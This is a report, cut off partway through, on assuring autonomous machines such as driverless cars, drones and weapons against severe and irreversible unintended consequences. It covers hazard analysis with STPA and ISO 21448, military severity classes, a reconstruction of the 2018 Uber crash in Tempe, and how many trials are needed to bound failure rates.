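# Assurance of autonomous systems against high-regret unintended consequences

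## What counts as a high-regret unintended consequence

An autonomous system is a machine with authority to choose and carry out actions, within set bounds, without a person directing each one. Examples include self-driving cars, delivery drones, crewless boats, farm robots, and weapons that pick their own targets once somebody has switched them on. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), by the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), distinguishes autonomous systems from automated ones. An autonomous system assesses the state of its environment and selects an action, usually in pursuit of a goal, while an automated one follows rules that permit no deviation.

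Autonomy is also different from artificial intelligence. Making a machine autonomous means delegating a task to it, and AI is one way the machine may carry out that task. Testers in the US armed forces use this distinction. Their main reference is the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025), issued for people who test such machines during development. It collects the policy, known difficulties and recommended methods for military systems that act physically on the ground, in water, in the air or in space.

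This report covers physical machines of that kind. Like the guidebook, it excludes business software and decision aids that only advise a person. But UNIDIR pointed out that advisory software may come to shape the choice of targets before anyone launches a weapon, in which case a definition that starts at the launch would miss part of how the weapon can fail.

### Assurance, hazards and the difference between reliable and safe

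Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence and argument, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. At a workshop that the Computing Research Association (2020) documented, the computer scientist Howard Shrobe defined it more loosely for autonomy, as the expectation that a system making its own decisions will very probably behave as expected and can explain itself. This definition leaves open the basis for the expectation, so a fleet owner could be relying only on a promise in a sales brochure. Assurance requires evidence, such as tests, analysis and records from use, and a structured argument that links it to a claim about a particular use in a particular setting. Engineers call the argument and its evidence a safety case. Some of the grounds for confidence may be built into the machine, as a runtime monitor that checks the main system while it operates and a simpler fallback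 behaviour that takes over when the monitor finds the main system unsafe.

Someone has to decide which risks are acceptable. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), the military standard known as MIL-STD-882E, defines acceptable risk as risk that the responsible authority is willing to take without further measures to reduce it. It also distinguishes a mishap, an event that causes death, injury or damage, from a hazard, a condition that could lead to a mishap. For an autonomous machine, a hazard can be described as a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions in its surroundings.

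An example shows why it matters to separate reliability from safety. A delivery robot travels on pavements with a camera mounted too high to see anything below knee height. This blind spot is a hazard whenever the robot moves, though it causes no harm until a toddler sits down in front of it. The robot may have delivered every parcel on time for a year without a broken part, but it is still unsafe because it can hit the child with every part working. A second robot halts whenever its camera picture is unclear, which happens a dozen times a day, and half its parcels arrive late. It is unreliable but safe, as long as a stationary robot hurts nobody.

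*Challenges of Reliability Assessment and Enhancement in Autonomous Systems* (Jenihhin, Sonza Reorda and colleagues, 2019) notes that neither reliability nor safety guarantees the other. It loosely defines reliability as how often a system fails, and safety as whether it fails in a safe way. These definitions fit the halting robot better than the blind one, which hurts somebody without failing. MIL-STD-882E defines safety more broadly, as freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury or damage. This definition doesn't mention failure and suits autonomy better.

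Whether a robot is safe when it halts depends on where it halts. On a level crossing, stopping may be the most dangerous thing it can do. Engineers therefore write down an operational design domain, the conditions of place, weather, speed, traffic and mission in which they intend the system to operate. Jenihhin and colleagues treat this as a way to reduce an unmanageable variety of circumstances to a countable number of cases. A safety claim holds only inside its domain. Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) concluded in *Assured Autonomy*, the report of a series of research workshops, that assurance depends on context and that nobody can settle it once and for all, because the surroundings may change abruptly and may include adversaries.

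An unintended consequence is an effect of the system's operation that its designers and users did not want, whether or not any part malfunctioned. It differs from unintended behaviour, which is what the machine itself does. A needless halt, for example, is unintended behaviour, and its consequence could be a delayed parcel or a derailed train. The US Air Force Scientific Advisory Board (2019) planned a study for fiscal year 2020, titled *Understanding and Avoiding Unintended Behaviors in Autonomous Systems*, to survey past cases, classify them and trace their origins. The study's premise was that a machine with enough inputs and adaptations can have a range of behaviour that nobody can fully know.

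Some unintended behaviours appear only when an autonomous system interacts with others. In their briefing *T&E Contributions to Avoiding Unintended Behaviors in Autonomous Systems*, Porter and Wojton (2020) say that unintended behaviours will likely arise from interactions with other decision-making agents, so testers need to test and model those interactions too. For example, a robot that behaves perfectly on an empty pavement may get stuck when it meets a second robot, because each waits for the other to move.

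### Building a definition of high regret

The phrase "high-regret" seems to have no standard definition. In *Autonomous Horizons*, a briefing he gave as Chief Scientist of the US Air Force, Greg Zacharias warned that autonomous decisions "can lead to high-regret actions, especially in uncertain environments", but he did not define the term. He connected it to whether people use such systems at all, since they must trust them first. He thought the risk was low in the commercial applications of the time, which mostly did repetitive tasks in benign surroundings, and high where armed forces apply force. His view of commercial applications is less convincing now that driverless cars share streets with pedestrians. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) uses a similar term, "high-stakes", for systems whose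 errors can be catastrophic and whose designers struggle to plan for every case.

As a working definition, a high-regret consequence is an unintended consequence so severe and so hard to reverse that those who fielded the system would wish they had chosen otherwise. Both conditions are necessary. Spread through a whole fleet and loss of trust increase the regret but are not enough on their own, so a minor collision that caused public panic would not count.

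Severity is the size of the harm an event causes, meaning how many people it killed or injured and how much property it destroyed. Irreversibility is a separate property, which depends on whether the harm can be undone. A driverless lorry that wrecks a bridge does severe damage, but money and a year or two of work will repair it. A pedestrian's death is permanent, and a crewless aircraft that fires on the wrong ship during a tense week may start a conflict that an apology will not stop.

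Spread matters because many autonomous machines run the same software. A tired driver endangers the people near one car, but a flaw in driving software is present in every car that runs it. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one flaw makes many units fail in the same way. Suppose each of 1,000 vehicles has a one in 1,000 chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, the owner should expect about one a day. If all the vehicles share a flaw triggered by weather that occurs on one day in 1,000, the average is still one failure a day, but the whole fleet fails on that day and no vehicles fail on the other 999. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, from the British defence laboratory Dstl, makes the need for assurance depend on exposure as well as on the likelihood and consequence of failure. Thousands of systems that run for years need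 a great deal of assurance, while a handful on a brief trial may need less.

Loss of trust has consequences beyond the accident itself. People who have watched a machine do something terrible may refuse it, withdraw it or leave it unused. This non-adoption gives up the machine's benefits along with its dangers. An organisation that badly needs the machine may instead keep using it, despite knowing that the risk is too high or never having shown it to be tolerable. This is accepted unsafe operation. Topcu and colleagues expected poor assurance to lead to either delayed adoption at scale or catastrophe, with "new and often unjustified risks" accepted along the way.

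Assurers want calibrated trust, meaning that people rely on a system as much as its reliability in the situation at hand warrants. Better machines alone do not produce this trust. *AI and autonomy in contested operations* (Daniels, 2026) treats acquiring military AI for battlefields with poor communications as one challenge, and building servicemembers' trust in it and their ability to use it responsibly as a related but distinct one. An accident can damage calibrated trust, since a crew that has seen one system fail may well stop relying on another that deserves their trust.

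### Regret in decision theory

Decision theorists use the word more narrowly. Somebody must choose among several actions without knowing which state the world is in. Once the state is known, the regret of the choice is the gap between the outcome it produced and the outcome that the best available choice would have produced in that same state. Write u(a, s) for the value of action a in state s. Then

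R(a, s) = max over b of u(b, s) − u(a, s),

where b runs over all the available actions. Regret is zero when the choice was the best one on offer, and it is never negative.

Imagine a port that must decide whether to replace its crewed tugs with autonomous ones. If the new software is sound, the change is worth $10 million to the port. If the software hides a serious flaw, the change costs $500 million. Keeping the old tugs is worth nothing extra either way. Fielding flawed tugs then carries a regret of $500 million, and refusing sound ones a regret of $10 million. (How to choose in the light of such figures is a question for the decision to field, restrict or refuse.)

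The formal idea of regret differs from the everyday one in three ways. First, refusing to use a system can also be regrettable. Topcu and colleagues count the lost opportunity of a technology that does not exist when people need it among the harms of poor assurance. Second, a disaster that no available choice would have prevented carries no regret, however terrible it is. An example is a freak wave that sinks an autonomous tug and would also have sunk a crewed one. Third, a large regret does not prove that anyone chose foolishly, since the port may have weighed everything it could know and been unlucky. Regret is measured in hindsight, but the assurer has to work beforehand, looking for the states of the world in which it would be enormous.

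### Existing categories: severity classes and unintended engagements

The US military already sorts harm in ways that overlap with high regret, using the four severity classes in MIL-STD-882E. The thresholds below come from the 2012 text. The current edition, the U.S. Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), is Change 1 to that standard. A mishap needs to meet only one criterion in a table row to qualify for that class.

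| Class | People | Environment | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Irreversible significant impact | $10 million or more |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injury or illness that may put at least three people in hospital | Reversible significant impact | $1 million to under $10 million |
| Marginal | Injury or illness costing at least one work day | Reversible moderate impact | $100,000 to under $1 million |
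| Negligible | Injury or illness costing no work day | Minimal impact | Under $100,000 |

The table accounts for irreversibility most plainly in the environment column, where it separates the top class from the one below. But the top class begins at a single death or a $10 million loss, so it includes a crash that kills one person, a crash that kills 300, and the loss of a replaceable $11 million drone over empty sea. Public trust is not among the criteria. The Catastrophic class therefore contains most high-regret consequences, but also some losses that are not high-regret.

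The standard then combines severity with probability, which ranges from Frequent to Improbable (generally less than one in a million), to assign a risk level of High, Serious, Medium or Low. A Catastrophic mishap is rated at least Medium, however improbable, unless engineers eliminate the hazard. A Negligible mishap is rated at most Medium, however frequent, so it never ranks above a Catastrophic one.

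Harm alone does not show that something went wrong with a weapon, so weapons need a category based on intent. One purpose of the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also known as Directive 3000.09, is to minimise the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements, in which a weapon system uses force against people or objects its operators did not mean to attack. UNIDIR similarly defines an accident with an autonomous weapon as harm to people whom nobody meant to harm, or harm at a time or place that nobody intended.

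An unintended engagement is defined by the category of target, and the regret it causes can be large or small. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* describes a Patriot missile battery shooting down a Royal Air Force Tornado and killing its crew, which was an unintended engagement and clearly high-regret. A missile wasted on an abandoned truck is also an unintended engagement, but may cause little regret. An autonomous supply lorry that drives into a crowd would be high-regret, yet it falls outside the directive because the department excluded unarmed platforms. The directive does include the wider idea of unintended consequences in the department's AI principles, which cover the ability to detect and avoid such consequences and to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour.

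### Two fleets with the same expected harm

Expected harm is the sum of each possible harm multiplied by its probability. Two systems can have the same expected harm and still need very different treatment. Suppose one port's autonomous tugs scrape the quay 100 times a year at $1,000 a scrape, for an expected harm of $100,000 a year. Another port's tugs never scrape the quay, but each year there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a fault in their shared software steers several of them into a crowded ferry, causing deaths and damage valued at $1 billion. The expected harm is again $100,000 a year. Under MIL-STD-882E, the scrapes rate as Medium at most. The ferry collision rates as Serious if assessors judge its probability to be Remote, the level just above Improbable, and as High if they judge it more likely.

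The two cases differ largely in how easily the owners can learn that they have underestimated the risk. If the tugs scraped the quay 100 times more often than their makers believed, they would hit it 27 times a day and the harbour master would know the same day. If the ferry collision were 100 times more likely, at one in 100 a year, the expected harm would be $10 million a year, but the port would still have about an 82 per cent chance of 20 years without a collision. At the lower risk the chance is 99.8 per cent, so 20 years without a collision would barely help the owners tell which risk they face.

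Engineers can also learn from scrapes. They can adjust the docking software after ten scrapes and check whether they become less frequent, and the port can budget for the damage. The other fault may go unnoticed until the ferry accident. By then, every port that bought the tugs is running the same software and has to decide that day whether to take its fleet out of service.

The two ports have the same calculated expected harm, but the figures for the ferry collision are usually uncertain and incomplete. The one in 10,000 comes from analysis and assumption, because nobody has a series of ferry collisions to count, and an error in it can stay hidden for the tugs' whole working life. The $1 billion usually leaves out the idle fleets and the lost trust. If the probability were as solid as the count of scrapes and the $1 billion included those losses, someone who cares only about expected harm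 could reasonably object that extra money spent on the ferry is money not spent on something likelier.

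## Finding out how the system could cause harm

Engineers can't estimate the probability of an event, such as a ferry collision, until someone has thought of it. They call the search for such events hazard analysis. Starting early helps because the design is still easy to change. The first task is to write down where and when the machine will operate.

### Writing down the operational design domain

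A good domain statement gives limits that somebody can check, such as "these 12 streets, in daylight, at up to 40 km/h, with visibility above 200 metres". It also specifies who or what checks each limit and what the machine does as it approaches one.

Such statements go wrong in much the same ways as other requirements for autonomous machines, which the Department of Defense describes to its testers as "often too broad or too narrow". A domain is too broad when it includes conditions that the designers never equipped the machine to handle. It is too vague when two competent people could disagree about whether the machine is inside it, as they could with "good weather". If the domain is narrow, the machine is more likely to end up outside it. A delivery robot approved only for dry pavements will still be outdoors when the rain starts, so engineers have to plan for conditions just outside the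 domain.

Uber's self-driving division tested its cars in Tempe, Arizona, in a domain that was both too wide and too vague. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described the domain in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), its report on a fatal crash. Uber allowed tests at up to 45 mph, on urban and rural roads but not highways, in most weather except heavy rain and snow. The software would engage only on routes Uber had already mapped, but it did not enforce the weather limits, so the employee in the driver's seat had to judge the weather. Uber set no limit on lighting, and none of the restrictions that the NTSB listed concerned other people's behavior. Pedestrians who crossed away from a crosswalk were therefore inside the domain, although the software's designers had made little provision for them.

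### STPA: losses and the loops that control them

In older methods of hazard analysis, analysts divide a machine into components, work out how each could fail, and combine the results. These methods work well for machines whose accidents begin with a broken part. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, argue that software-heavy systems also have accidents in which every component meets its requirements, because of how the components interact. Their method, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts ask who or what gives each command, based on what information, and when that command would be dangerous.

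Analysts first list the losses that stakeholders refuse to accept, such as a death, a wrecked vehicle or a failed mission. They then list the hazards, which are system states that would lead to those losses in a worst-case environment. One example is "aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground". "Brake failure" is a possible cause of a hazard rather than a hazard itself, and an analyst who begins with one cause may overlook the others. "Aircraft in flight" is not a hazard either, because aircraft have to fly. Leveson and Thomas advise keeping the list to about seven to ten hazards and never using the word "unsafe" in them, because the list is supposed to define what unsafe means. Analysts then rewrite each hazard as a constraint that rules it out, for example that the aircraft must keep a minimum distance from objects on the ground.

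The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who controls what. Commands run down the diagram and feedback runs up. On an airliner, the flight crew sets the automatic brake, the brake unit commands the wheel brakes, and sensors report wheel speed and whether the wheels are carrying weight. Each controller has a process model of the thing it controls, which may be a pilot's mental picture or a set of variables in software. The diagram can extend to managers and regulators, and drawing it sometimes immediately exposes a flaw, such as a controller that lacks the feedback it needs to choose a safe command.

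### One command, four ways to go wrong

In the third step, analysts ask when each command would be dangerous. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four kinds of unsafe control action. The table applies them to "brake", using their example of an aircraft's automatic brake and adding a driverless car for comparison.

| Kind of unsafe action | Aircraft | Driverless car |
|---|---|---|
| The controller does not give the command | No braking after landing, although the crew has armed the system | No braking for a person in the car's lane |
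| The controller gives the command when it is dangerous | Braking during a normal take-off | Hard braking on a clear motorway with a lorry close behind |
| The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | Braking begins too long after touchdown | Braking begins when the person is too near for the car to stop |
| The command stops too soon or lasts too long | Braking ends before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed | The car releases its brakes while the person is still crossing |

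A command of the wrong strength or direction belongs in the second row. The aircraft might brake too gently, or brake harder on one side and swerve.

Every entry must specify a context, because whether braking is safe depends on the circumstances. Analysts then turn each entry into a requirement, such as that the car must start braking within a stated time of a person entering its lane. They must not delete an entry just because a safeguard exists. An automatic brake fault stays on the list even if a pilot could override the brake, because in the worst case the pilot might react too late.

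Leveson and Thomas call the four kinds of unsafe control action provably complete. This is true of the table's categories, but people still have to think of the contexts in which an action would be unsafe, so a team can fill in every row without considering a person pushing a bicycle.

### From unsafe action to loss scenario

The fourth step explains how each unsafe action could come about, and how a safe command could fail to take effect. *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) sorts the explanations into four classes according to where the control loop goes wrong. The controller may make a bad decision despite having good information, or its information may be false, late or missing. A safe command may not reach the machinery, or may reach it and have no useful effect. Analysts write broad scenarios for each class first, then refine them, which makes it harder to fixate on one explanation.

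Leveson and Thomas recount a 2012 accident in Moscow, an example of a loss scenario that analysts could easily miss if they looked only for broken parts. A Tupolev airliner touched down softly in a crosswind, and the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate. The thrust reversers, which redirect engine power to slow the aircraft, therefore stayed shut. The pilots expected them to open as usual and applied high engine power, which instead pushed the aircraft forwards into a highway embankment.

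STPA produces a list of things to prevent but doesn't estimate how often they will happen, and its diagrams leave out purely physical relations, such as a hot component next to a fuel line. Analysts can also ask what would happen if the software's process model were wrong, but if the software is a trained network, they may be unable to read that model to find out when it is wrong.

### ISO 21448 and harm with nothing broken

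ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles published in 2022, covers the safety of the intended functionality. It deals with vehicles that work as built but whose specification or performance falls short, and with misuse that their makers could reasonably foresee. For example, a working camera may fail to pick out a white trailer against a bright sky. The bright sky is then a triggering condition, a circumstance that turns the shortfall into dangerous behaviour. A companion standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions such as a dead sensor.

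The standard sorts driving situations by whether the engineers know about them and whether the vehicle handles them safely.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The car stops for a person at a marked crossing, as tests have confirmed | Low sun blinds the camera, as engineers have seen in trials |
| Unknown | Nobody has considered a fallen kite on the road, but the car would steer round it | Nobody has considered a person carrying a mirror, and the car would drive into them |

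Engineers deal with known unsafe situations by redesigning the vehicle or by restricting the conditions it operates in, for instance by keeping it off the road when the sun is low. Unknown unsafe situations are harder, because somebody has to discover them first. Engineers can find some through analysis with STPA, and others through road trials and simulation. The work ends when the remaining risk is acceptable, which requires a judgement about situations nobody has found. A team that drives for a month without finding a new problem learns little about how bad the next one could be.

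### Six causes and their signs

*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) lists flawed assumptions, missing requirements, human confusion and interactions between systems among the causes that STPA can help anticipate. Separating six causes is useful for autonomous machines because each leaves different evidence, though one accident may involve several.

When a requirement is wrong or missing, every unit behaves the same way every time, and the machine passes its tests because the testers worked from the same requirements. Leveson and Thomas attribute the loss of the Mars Polar Lander to a missing requirement. The lander's legs produced false touchdown signals as they unfolded. Such noise was normal, but the software requirements did not mention it, and the software shut down the descent engines 40 metres above the surface.

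In misperception, the sensors register an object, but the software gives it the wrong label, position or speed. These errors are more erratic. Logs may show an object's label changing from moment to moment, or two sensors disagreeing, and the software may perceive the same object correctly an hour later in different light.

The software sometimes misperceives its surroundings because conditions differ from its training data, the examples it learned from. These errors may look random across a fleet, but they tend to cluster in one city, one season or one type of vehicle. High test scores offer little reassurance if the test examples came from the same collection as the training examples.

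Interactions between components appear only when somebody puts the parts together. Leveson and Thomas describe a navy pilot who aimed at the aircraft in front, as the test plan required, and fired a dummy missile. The software had a feature, apparently unknown to everyone involved, that substituted another missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna was in the dummy missile's path, so the aircraft fired a live missile instead. Systems with different owners can also interfere with each other. Ferries in Washington State came to a standstill after a car-hire company fitted an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off, as cars parked on a ferry do.

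Minor incidents in which an autonomous system appears blameless often contain evidence of how other people react to it. According to the NTSB, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018, excluding the fatal crash. In 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car, and 25 of those were rear-end crashes. These figures are a good reason to investigate whether the cars braked in ways that surprised people, although they don't prove it, because ordinary drivers also get hit from behind.

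Deliberate interference makes any estimate based on ordinary use less reliable. The worst glare seldom coincides with the busiest crossing by chance, but an attacker can wait until it does. Typical signs of interference are failures that recur at one spot, or position readings that jump when a false satellite signal is present. The only interference in Uber's record is mild, consisting of two incidents in which a passing pedestrian vandalised a stationary car. ISO 21448 leaves attacks to other standards, but analysts can use STPA for both security and safety.

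### The US military's safety precepts

An analysis depends heavily on who carries it out, and armed forces buy from many contractors. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) gives contractors a common starting point of 36 general precepts, of which nine cover programme management, 12 cover operation and 15 cover design. Specialists from across the military departments contributed to the guide, which updates a 2007 guide and supplements the hazard work that MIL-STD-882E requires.

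The precepts do not dictate solutions. A programme may depart from a precept if it records the engineering reason and the official who accepts the risk reviews any resulting increase. When engineers identify a new hazard, they are supposed to write a new precept for it.

The guide also defines some terms that an STPA diagram needs. A command entity is always a human in authority. A control entity may be a human or software, and it controls the machine only while it has authorisation. The guide's list of safety challenges includes "perverse instantiation", in which an AI system causes unintended harm in order to complete its mission. For example, a supply lorry ordered to arrive by noon might take a short cut through a crowded market. General precepts of this kind are based on what earlier engineers learned, so they are weakest against hazards specific to one design, which is a reason to use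 them alongside STPA.

### Tempe, 18 March 2018

One of Uber's test cars, a modified Volvo XC90, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, at 9:58 on a Sunday evening as she pushed a bicycle across a road at a point with no crosswalk. The road was dry and the street lights were on. Uber's software was driving, with one employee, the vehicle operator, behind the wheel. The NTSB found no mechanical defect that could have affected the car's performance, and the driving system had reported no fault during the trip. Investigators used the system's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash.

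| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Prediction and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Radar detects her; no predicted path into the car's way |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and moving along the next lane |
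| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer round |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; software recognises an emergency and holds off braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Hold ends; software sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | Operator takes the wheel |

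The sensors detected her in good time, but the software never predicted that she was crossing the road. It predicted an object's path from its past positions, but discarded those positions whenever the object's label changed, as hers did repeatedly. The software also assigned each object a goal based on its label. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane and that unknown objects would stay where they were. It could predict a crossing away from a crosswalk only for objects it had consistently labelled as pedestrians, and it never gave her that label.

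Uber deliberately built in the delay in braking because of false alarms, since a car that brakes violently for nothing is also dangerous. The software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required deceleration above 7 metres per second squared (about 0.7 g) or a very abrupt build-up of braking. It then held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when this second began. After the delay, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that could still prevent the collision, and would not brake hard merely to soften the impact.

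A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that removing the one-second hold would not have prevented the collision. The software also limited how fast braking could build up, and under that limit the car would still have hit her at roughly 30 to 35 mph if it had braked immediately. Under the looser limit that Uber adopted afterwards, the impact speed would have been a little over 20 mph. Most of the time available for braking had already passed because the software had failed to predict her path.

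The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber's engineers had it switched off whenever their software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement with its system active. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed ideal sensors, but a British research centre's track test with a dummy and a bicycle also suggested that the braking would have helped.

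That left the operator, who had a television programme streaming on her phone throughout the trip and spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving looking down towards it. Her last look down began about six seconds before the impact and lasted about five. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to begin a response that prevented the crash. It described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the loss of attention in people who monitor a machine that rarely fails.

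Her employer had done little to guard against this. Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to log events. It then gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. In the checks they did make between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against phones. Investigators found no sign that anyone had checked this operator's recordings before the crash. The division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager.

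The NTSB gave the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed as contributing factors Uber's weak risk assessment and poor oversight of operators, Herzberg's crossing, possibly under the influence of drugs, and Arizona's lax supervision of testing. That ranking is open to question. Thomas (2015) warned of "root cause seduction", the habit of settling on one cause, usually the person nearest the accident, because it gives an illusion of control. Replacing this operator would not have fixed the discarded histories, the disconnected Volvo brakes or the unwatched recordings.

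### What an analyst could have seen beforehand

Several of these findings closely match entries in an STPA analysis. The first entry for a brake command would be "no braking for a person in the car's lane", and the search for its causes leads to what the software predicts about people outside crosswalks. The one-second hold would come under braking too late. A control structure would have shown that the operator was responsible for emergencies but got no alert when one began. One level up, it would have shown that managers were responsible for the operators' attention but made little use of the feedback they had. The rule against deleting an entry because a safeguard exists also applies, since Uber's design relied on the operator to make up for what the software could not do.

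Hindsight makes it easy to overstate what this analysis would have caught. Anyone who knows how Herzberg died can pick out the right row of the table, but an analyst in 2017 would have had hundreds of rows and nothing to single that one out. The hold addressed another legitimate entry in the table, hard braking for no reason, and a competent team might have approved it on the understanding that the operator was watching. Experience was also reassuring, since Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and ten years of crash records for that stretch of road showed no pedestrian injuries. An analyst working from a high-level diagram could easily have missed that the code discarded Herzberg's tracking history when her label changed.

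Evidence from before the crash is a better guide to what Uber could have foreseen. Uber trained operators on a closed track where motorised dummies played jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they routinely met real ones. People crossing away from crosswalks were therefore a known situation in the terms of ISO 21448, and Uber could have tested whether the software handled them safely. Supervisors had also already caught operators using phones. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' affiliate Cruise, put two people in the car, so this precaution was not unusual.

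A fair test of STPA would give analysts only material from before an accident, without telling them the outcome. Leveson and Thomas report that in some comparisons, analysts who had not been told of an accident found its cause only when they used STPA. They developed and teach the method, and their handbook refers readers to workshop presentations instead of describing the comparisons, so the claim needs independent support. A company can guard against hindsight more simply by dating its list of unsafe actions and recording its decision about each one before the first road test.

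## Setting a tolerable failure rate and working out what trials can show

STPA gives engineers a list of things to prevent. They also have to set a tolerable rate for each one and work out whether trials can show that the system meets it.

### Choosing a target

The obvious target for driverless cars is to kill fewer people per mile than the human drivers they replace, which would save lives. But the result depends on which drivers are used for comparison. The human average includes people who are drunk or half asleep, so a car could beat it and still drive worse than a sober, alert adult. The victims may also be different people, perhaps fewer passengers and more pedestrians. Many weapons have no usable benchmark, because reliable counts of how often human crews fire at the wrong target are scarce.

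The public may also expect more of a machine than of a person. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) quote Herbert Diess, then head of Volkswagen, as saying that a tenfold improvement on human drivers "is nowhere near good enough". Germany had about 3,200 road deaths a year, and he thought that even 320 caused by driverless cars would be a disaster. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a target 100 or even 1,000 times better than human drivers as widely accepted. One executive's remark is weak support for that, but the industry's history also suggests that public expectations are high. In *Rise of the machines*, a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) observe that two crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down programmes: Uber's in Tempe, and one in which a Cruise car dragged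 a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

A British employer has a different duty, which is to make risk "as low as reasonably practicable". It must keep adding safety measures until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth. Suppose a second radar on a port's autonomous tugs would prevent harm worth $500,000. The port must buy it at $200,000, and probably at $600,000, which is only slightly above the benefit. It may refuse at $50 million. A maker whose cars already beat human drivers must still make them safer if the cost isn't grossly disproportionate. Under this rule, Uber would have had to justify switching off the Volvo's emergency braking however good its cars' average record was. But the rule doesn't give testers a numerical target, so regulators usually add a maximum level of risk that can't be exceeded on grounds of cost.

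Aviation regulators set a fixed limit on the failure rate for each class of severity. A catastrophic failure, one that would prevent continued safe flight and landing, must be so unlikely that nobody expects it during the operational life of all aircraft of one type. Bloomfield and Rushby put that life at 100 million to a billion flights of about 90 minutes each, which implies a limit of roughly one failure in a billion hours. A human driver in the United States has a fatal accident about once in 100 million miles, or once in four million hours at 25 mph. A car 1,000 times safer than a human driver would have one about every four billion hours, which is a stricter standard than the one for airliners.

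If each severity class has a fixed tolerable failure rate, engineers can't offset a possible disaster with a good record on minor failures. But somebody has to choose the rates and draw the boundaries between classes, and it may be impossible to demonstrate that a system meets a rate written into a standard.

### How an average can hide a catastrophe

A hypothetical driverless fleet covers a billion miles a year. Human drivers would kill about 11 people over that distance, and the fleet's ordinary crashes kill three a year. The fleet's shared software also contains a fault that has a one in 100 chance each year of sending cars through red lights across a whole city, killing 400 people. The fault raises the fleet's average from three deaths a year to seven, so the fleet still meets the human benchmark.

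As with the ferry collision, many years would probably pass before the disaster. Until then the fleet's record would show three deaths a year, and its owners could sincerely claim to be nearly four times safer than people. A separate limit on events that kill many people at once would stop them, where a target for the average would not, but only if someone had identified the fault and estimated its probability. Averages can hide smaller differences in the same way, so it helps to set targets for pedestrians, each city and driving in the dark as well as for the total.

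### What a run of successes proves

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the result of one trial has no influence on the next. It then succeeds n times in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. After n successes, testers can ask how large p would have to be to make such a run implausible. By convention, they draw the line at 5 per cent. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure probability:

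p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small.

If a navy fires an autonomous weapon 30 times in live trials without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is 9.5 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. A weapon with that failure rate would still pass all 30 trials one time in 20. To bring the limit down to 1 per cent, the navy needs 299 successes in a row, which it can seldom afford with an expensive weapon. It also has to start counting again if a shot fails and engineers change the software, because the earlier successes came from a different system.

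The limit applies only to conditions like those of the trials. Thirty shots on a clear day at an empty range do not show how the weapon behaves among fishing boats in fog. If the navy divides the shots equally among five kinds of conditions, each kind gets six, and the limit for each is 39 per cent. Testers of ordinary weapons fill such gaps by reasoning from the conditions they tried to those in between. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), written at the Institute for Defense Analyses for the US military, warns that this reasoning fails when testers can't see how a system makes its decisions. It adds that a contractor's property rights can turn an otherwise understandable system into a black box, and that this has already happened with several systems.

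### The miles needed for a claim about deaths

RAND, an American research institute, applied this reasoning to driverless cars in 2016. It used the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Treating each mile as a trial and dividing three by that rate gives a requirement of about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

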